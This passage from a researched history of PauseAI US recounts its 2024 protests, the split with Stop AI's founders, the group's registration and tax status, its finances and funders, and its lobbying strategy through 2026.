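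Samin was right about the announcement, since one more sentence would have told people what the work was. His view that the policy change was irrelevant was less well supported. OpenAI's spokesperson had told The Intercept that the update was meant to provide "the ability to have these discussions" about national security, so the old wording had evidently been some obstacle. Elmore's prediction also seemed more plausible by October, when Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) described OpenAI as apparently moving into defense contracts.

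### The protest before the Seoul summit

On Monday 13 May 2024, a week before the second AI summit, in Seoul, PauseAI held another international day of protest. Protests took place in thirteen countries, according to TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) counted fourteen cities. The United States had protests in at least two cities, San Francisco and New York, so both figures can be correct if it had no others and every other country had protests in only one city.

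In San Francisco the protesters returned to OpenAI, this time in the morning and with only the general demand. OpenAI was presenting a faster version of ChatGPT that day, with new voice and video features. KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* reported about a dozen people, with signs such as "When in doubt, pause" and "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." Their spokesperson was Liron Shapira, the podcaster who later interviewed Elmore. The group was not asking for a pause in routine AI products. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's request for comment.

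The number of countries with PauseAI protests had roughly doubled since October, but the San Francisco crowd was smaller than in February and about half the 25 that Elmore had counted at Meta. London, where the movement had been active longest, drew about 20. The time of day may explain some of the drop in San Francisco, since the February protest had started at the end of the working day. But Elmore had told The Inside View before February that she had "reached a plateau in numbers" and was looking for ways to achieve more with a small group.

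An early version of PauseAI's (2024) announcement repeated the October demands almost word for word. At Bletchley, 28 governments had signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it did not limit training. Fewer governments and companies planned to go to Seoul. Meindertsma called for an international treaty.

### The break with the founders of Stop AI

Kirchner and another activist, Guido Reichstadter, were involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. She said they had wanted to break the law as a form of civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects.

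The break came some time between 12 February 2024, when Kirchner and Elmore were still protesting together, and October, when he and Reichstadter were preparing to blockade OpenAI under the new name. Kirchner already had his own group in February, so Elmore was probably excluding an ally who took part in PauseAI's activities rather than dismissing a member of her staff.

Shortly before the February protest, Elmore had told The Inside View that PauseAI would stage "no disruptions". She did not think disruption was always wrong, but PauseAI was among the first groups in the field, and she wanted its conduct to be "unimpeachable" and its message plain, without publicity tricks. She was also trying to reach older people and Republicans, and to run events that anyone could join with a homemade sign. Arrests would probably have kept many of these people away. She did like the idea of another organization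 performing stunts, as PETA does for animals, and within months there was one whose actions went beyond stunts.

A Stop AI organizer who worked with Kirchner and Reichstadter made the opposite case in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), without discussing the break. The protesters planned to sit down in front of OpenAI's gate at noon on 21 October 2024, be arrested, and return after each release until the court kept them in jail. The organizer argued that even a few people could be a persistent nuisance to the company this way and show a worried public that it was possible to act. Because a blockade does not need a crowd, the plan was a way around the shortage of people that Elmore also faced.

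At trial they would plead necessity, a defense for people who commit a crime in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. The organizer acknowledged that climate activists had tried this with mixed results, but hoped that winning would leave Stop AI free to block AI offices and data centers. That hope was optimistic, since one acquittal would not bind other courts. The organizer also insisted on nonviolence and refused to work with anyone who had other plans, so both groups rejected violence but disagreed about breaking the law.

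They also disagreed about how strong their claims should be. In its press release, Stop AI put the chance of AGI causing human extinction above 99%, arguing that nobody could prove such a system would stay safe indefinitely. One reader warned that the figure would make the group look like cranks, because few experts, even those worried about AI, agreed with it. Another replied that climate groups had succeeded while disagreeing with experts. The organizer broadly accepted the criticism of the press release. Kirchner kept to his original aim, and in May 2025 he told Campbell that Stop AI wanted a permanent ban (*SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence*, 2025).

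Stop AI carried out its threat to obstruct OpenAI. In February 2025 police detained members who had chained the company's front doors shut, and they were still awaiting trial when police arrested Reichstadter again that December, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. By then Kirchner had gone missing after allegedly assaulting a colleague in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI said it had removed both founders in 2025 and had always been nonviolent.

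Elmore had long argued that a radical group makes moderates look reasonable. But when a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026, reporters questioned both organizations, whose names are easy to confuse. Both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore had a rule against breaking the law, but she was still drawn into the story because the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, and Elmore pointed out that PauseAI US used separate channels for organizing. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of extinction can radicalize anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's new leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, because organizing would "give people something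 other than violence to do".

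## Registering PauseAI US, and its first money, staff and aims

### Registration and tax status

PauseAI US began as a nonprofit public benefit corporation, the form that California law provides for charities. Supporters in Britain had incorporated their own company four weeks earlier, on 28 December 2023, according to PauseAI Global's *Legal information*. A fuller version of that page dates the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global to 13 February 2024. Elmore therefore registered PauseAI US three weeks before the foundation existed, although Meindertsma had been running the movement since May 2023.

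Registration in California did not exempt the new corporation from federal tax. Elmore had to apply separately to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for 501(c)(3) status, which she warned could take more than a year and a half. She wanted to approach foundations sooner, so she found a fiscal sponsor, a tax-exempt charity that receives donations on behalf of a project without that status. Her sponsor was Manifund, where she had asked for money in 2023. Donors legally gave to Manifund, which kept 5% and passed on the rest. Austin Chen of Manifund wrote in a comment on the PauseAI US fundraising page that the fee was specific to this agreement and that the site's other grantees paid nothing. Some sponsors also handle a project's bookkeeping and taxes, but PauseAI US paid its own bookkeeper and tax preparer. Elmore planned to leave the arrangement as soon as the IRS approved her application.

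It is not certain when the IRS approved the tax exemption. One summary of the tax record dates the exemption to October 2024, but in a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum that November (PauseAI US, 2024), Elmore said she was still waiting and might wait several more months. October is probably not when the exemption took effect, because the IRS normally backdates exemptions to an organization's formation. It could be when the IRS made its decision, if the news took some weeks to reach Elmore. She announced the approval when she closed her winter fundraising appeal, which fits this explanation. The organization's 2024 return lists it as a 501(c)(3) but does not settle the date.

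Elmore also applied for 501(c)(4) status for a second body, the PauseAI US Action Fund, which could lobby without a limit. She did not need it urgently, because PauseAI US could itself lobby within a limit. A charity can choose, through the 501(h) election, to have the IRS judge its lobbying by how much it spends, and Elmore put the limit for PauseAI US at roughly 20% of expenditure. In 2024 the organization attributed $21,752 to lobbying, about 9% of its spending. It reported no related organizations that year, which suggests that the Action Fund was not yet operating.

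### The division of work with PauseAI Global

Michael Dickens, a donor, asked on the fundraising page how to choose between PauseAI US and PauseAI Global. He would have preferred to give to a single organization that could spend the money wherever it was most needed. Elmore replied that the two were separate mainly because PauseAI US lobbied and had to follow American lobbying law closely. She said PauseAI Global would ideally incubate national organizations, which would then run most of the programs.

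Elmore told Dickens to give to PauseAI US, acknowledging that she was biased. Dickens was already leaning that way because most of the big AI companies have their headquarters in the United States. Elmore agreed, and she also thought her organization was better run. PauseAI Global had no full-time employees, she wrote, and Meindertsma ran most of it alongside a for-profit company. He wanted to pay stipends to volunteers, including some in leadership positions, while she wanted to hire employees to direct volunteers in a fixed program of protests and grassroots lobbying. She granted that PauseAI Global had a better website, a larger Discord server and a stronger social media presence. But both organizations said they wanted local groups that met in person, and she thought a digital community attracted the wrong people for that.

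Meindertsma did not answer this criticism on the page. PauseAI Global's *About Us* describes the relationship in friendlier terms, with national organizations "each running their own campaigns while we coordinate globally". He served as secretary of PauseAI US's first board, so he evidently accepted the separation, whether or not he agreed with her criticism of his management. The treasurer was Tyler Johnston, probably the animal advocate who had commented on the Meta protest. All five board members were unpaid.

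The separation was less clear in daily work. An undated list of PauseAI teams shows Elmore leading the protest team and Felix De Simone, who became her organizing director, leading the lobbying and general management teams. A volunteer's plan from September 2024 was labeled a PauseAI US project but put Meindertsma in charge of "Exec. Oversight".

The two organizations have since grown further apart. PauseAI Global now has a chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and directors for organizing and communications, with Meindertsma chairing the board, so part of Elmore's criticism is out of date. When Fournes and a colleague appealed for money in 2026, they said the appeal did not cover PauseAI US, which had different leaders and a different approach. One reader objected that nobody could judge PauseAI Global without understanding what PauseAI US had done. A staff member promised a fuller account of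 the organizations' shared history and said their similar names already confused people.

### The accounts for 2024 and the winter appeal

PauseAI US filed its first tax return for 2024. Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' returns, gives these figures:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $288,319 |
| Expenses | $249,095 |
| Salaries, payroll tax and benefits (part of expenses) | $206,554 |
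| Cash at the end of the year | $113,534 |
| Loans from officers or directors, still owed | $64,676 |

About 83% of the spending went to staff. Elmore had not been able to pay herself before the organization formally existed, and she later gave up more salary when it ran short of money. She said PauseAI US still owed her this back pay, which probably accounts for much of the $64,676. She had promised to give 10% of her income to charity and counted some of the unpaid salary as her donation for the year.

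In November, Elmore announced that PauseAI US had money only until the end of December, although it finished the year with a surplus of $39,224. She had done little dedicated fundraising before the autumn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given PauseAI US several "speculation grants", which it makes ahead of its main round, and Elmore was surprised when PauseAI US received nothing in the main round.

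She asked for $150,000 to last until the middle of 2025. This was half of the expected annual budget, which included $260,000 for salaries, $24,000 for operations and up to $15,000 for events. If she raised too little, she would be the only employee, on a salary that covered living in the Bay Area, and would keep a few activities going while she looked for money.

The appeal raised about $100,000, enough for roughly four months. Greg Colbourn, who had supported Elmore before her first large grant in 2023, gave $90,000 of it by donating one bitcoin. Chen helped him route the gift to avoid British capital gains tax, which let him give about 32% more. Colbourn said he intended to give PauseAI Global a similar amount, and urged other people with more than a million dollars to do the same because there was "no point being rich when the world ends".

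Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, which draws on tax filings, lists a $100,000 grant in 2024 from Manifund's legal entity for work "through Q2" of 2025, evidently the money from the appeal. Without it, PauseAI US would have ended 2024 with a deficit of about $61,000. The September plan had strongly favored raising a dollar from each of PauseAI's thousand or more members over having a few big donors, on the grounds that politicians are impressed by numbers of people, but two months later one man gave about nine-tenths of the money raised by the appeal.

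### Why larger funders stayed away

Elmore did not yet know why the Survival and Flourishing Fund had turned her down in the main round. Some forum readers suspected a conflict of interest because the fund's backer, Jaan Tallinn, had invested in AI companies. Elmore said Tallinn left the decisions to others for this reason, but that those people might favor the industry more than they realized. Another participant, whom she accepted as better informed, agreed that Tallinn generally did not vote on grants but doubted that his investments were the reason. The fund had also given her earlier grants with Tallinn's money, which makes a simple conflict of interest a less likely explanation. By late 2025 she was again listing the fund among her funders.

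She was more definite about Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in EA, writing that it "will not fund us for political reasons", though she did not say there what those reasons were. About a year later she wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a Pause, and accused it of lying to her to serve Anthropic's interests. This is Elmore's account of private dealings, and she offered no documents to support it. A refusal alone would not show bad faith, since a funder might have judged protests a poor use of money.

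Elmore also presented her distance from Open Philanthropy as an advantage in the EA Forum's donation election, in which readers vote on how to divide a pot of money among charities. Her main rival at that point was the Animal Welfare Fund, to which she had often donated. She argued that a small grant would matter more to a young political group that many funders excluded. PauseAI US was for a time the highest-placed organization working on existential risk, but it finished too low to receive money. Elmore later said that answering voters' questions had taken a lot of time, though it brought in some separate donations.

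### Three employees and a long list of projects

PauseAI US had three employees in 2024. As executive director, Elmore set the strategy and did all the fundraising. De Simone had been lobbying in Washington since August. He had organized for EA at the University of Chicago and worked on environmental campaigns, including successful ones for clean energy legislation in Massachusetts and limits on bee-killing pesticides in California. By his own count, he met with about 60 state legislative offices during those two campaigns. Lee Green, hired shortly before the November appeal, became director of operations after more than twenty years in consulting. Elmore wanted Green to fix the organization's administration and legal compliance so that she could concentrate on strategy and fundraising.

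For the first half of 2025 they promised a protest every quarter, flyering and a social event every month, a newsletter, and at least two public events on lobbying. De Simone also ran workshops on Discord where people wrote to officials together. Some of these workshops had supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Other workshops produced letters expressing hope for a treaty, addressed to people attending an AI safety conference in the United States.

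Elmore was working with Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, on a possible successor to SB 1047. They hoped to put a measure on California's 2026 ballot that would make AI companies strictly liable for harm their systems caused, even if the companies had not been careless. She called this one of the more speculative projects. PauseAI US was also working with representatives of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and it hoped to be a plaintiff in lawsuits against AI companies. It had joined a coalition for a "Baruch Plan for AI", named after the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

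Louis Berman, a volunteer, made a more eccentric proposal in PauseAI US's *Gov’t Action Kit* (2024). He wanted to send parcels to some 600 recipients, including every member of Congress, every governor and the president, and 200 more to news outlets. Each would hold a signed letter, two of Berman's own books, a postcard of facts, a T-shirt, a baseball cap and stickers. He budgeted $50,000, or about $62 a kit, and pledged $10,000 of it himself. He insisted that this was education, not lobbying, and left out draft legislation. He also admitted that PauseAI "hasn't had all that much success with grassroots lobbying", because its message was so hard to sell and no government had acted on its proposal.

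This was a lot for three people, and Elmore conveyed the scale of the Washington work more accurately when she described it as the foundation of a lobbying program. The 2024 return lists $21,752 for lobbying, compared with $68,453 for education and $55,625 for volunteers and community.

### How protests and lobbying were meant to work

Elmore told donors that PauseAI US could do good even if it never won a treaty. She expected most of its effect to come from moving the Overton window. She thought the public wondered why nobody was protesting in the streets if AI companies were doing something so dangerous. A visible protest would answer that question and show how high the stakes were, even to people who never read an argument about alignment. Changes in public opinion would then affect what elected officials thought and did.

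Lobbying had the same purpose. De Simone would ask for more than other AI safety groups did, which Elmore expected to make those groups' proposals look moderate. His authority would come from supporters rather than from money or prestige.

One forum participant found the case for protests strong but was less sure about lobbying. They asked what PauseAI US would add, since other groups, including the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, already talked to policymakers. De Simone answered that those two worked mostly on domestic regulation, while he argued for a treaty. He had spoken to 16 congressional offices, from both parties, and often found that nobody in them had heard of the risk of losing control of AI. Some offices were more receptive than he expected, occasionally even to a pause.

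De Simone had also learned to choose his words, calling a pause "pro-safe innovation" and comparing it to the rules for aviation and nuclear power. His hardest task was to answer the claim that the United States had to build advanced AI before China did. He argued that superintelligence was more like a doomsday device that would kill everyone, regardless of who built it, than a weapon that benefits its owner. He offered skeptics examples of nuclear agreements and ideas for verification, such as tracking chips and detecting large training runs. The argument is strong if officials accept his premise that nobody could control the system, but those who think the winner would stay in control have little reason to be persuaded.

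Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and another participant asked whether an administration focused on defense and China would make this harder. The participant also worried that public advocacy would divide people along party lines. Elmore replied that PauseAI US was bipartisan and would do much the same work whoever was in office. She criticized what she saw as an EA habit of abandoning a cause when it meets opposition. Her reply gave a good reason to keep going but did little to answer the worry about polarization, except that De Simone was meeting with both parties.

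Someone who doubted that AI would cause extinction, but worried about misinformation and lost jobs, asked what PauseAI US could offer. Elmore said a Pause would help with all of these, so people did not have to agree on which danger mattered most. A donor named Jason considered this one of the organization's strengths. He thought voters would understand job losses more easily than extinction, even if some funders preferred to hear about extinction.

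Nobody found a good way to test whether the strategy worked. One participant suggested a bet, decided by an outside judge, on whether PauseAI could within five years point to clear successes or show that it had cut existential risk by 0.005 percentage points. Elmore thought that devising such a bet would waste time and obscure the real disagreements. Such a small change in risk would be nearly impossible to measure, but a shift in the Overton window is hard to measure too, and she did not propose another test. Donors could count protests and meetings, but they had to take the effect on policy largely on trust.

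### The organization in 2025 and 2026

PauseAI US carried out some of the plans late and in a different form. According to Reletter's directory entry *PauseAI US*, the newsletter is monthly and reached its eighth issue in February 2026, so it probably began around July 2025, just after the period for which Elmore had promised it. On the donation site Every.org, PauseAI US later listed its three main areas of work as media, volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying, and did not mention the ballot measure.

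Volunteers became much more important. PauseAI US says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. It recruited group leaders to work five to ten hours a week without pay, and by then it was campaigning for state and federal safeguards as well as a treaty. De Simone had planned to speak to more than 50 further congressional offices in six months. This work seems to have continued at a good pace, given the 194 meetings, though some of them may have been repeat meetings with the same office.

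These are the organization's own figures, and its counting methods were basic. At one stage it tracked calls with a Google form and tried to raise $10,000 for proper software. It knew then of more than a thousand calls, including 500 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. PauseAI US said those 500 calls helped defeat the proposal, but the proposal had many other opponents, so there is no way to isolate the calls' effect.

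In April 2026 PauseAI US held its first national conference on grassroots lobbying in Washington. PauseAI US's *PauseCon US* had advertised it as the group's biggest event of the year. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account, describes lobbying training, meetings and a protest. The attendee found the strategy more reasonable than expected and left more supportive. Local organizers shared methods, such as recruiting at festivals and contacting the same representative repeatedly.

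PauseAI US still had only three employees, including Elmore, around the end of 2025, although its network had grown. She projected a budget of $440,000 for the coming year without any major expansion, over three-quarters more than the organization had spent in 2024. She wanted to raise $1 million to hire more people and build a reserve. By then she no longer considered herself an effective altruist and had stopped trying to persuade the movement, which she accused of siding with the AI industry.

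Elmore had found support elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute announced a recommended grant of $200,000 that May, about 45% of the projected budget (*PauseAI US*, 2026). The institute's open letter had first drawn her to the cause, and Goldman described the institute as the largest single funder of the wider PauseAI movement. Gates, who had founded another grassroots group, wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that money remained scarce for such groups. Gates argued that a constant shortage can make organizations too cautious to attempt the ambitious work they exist to do.
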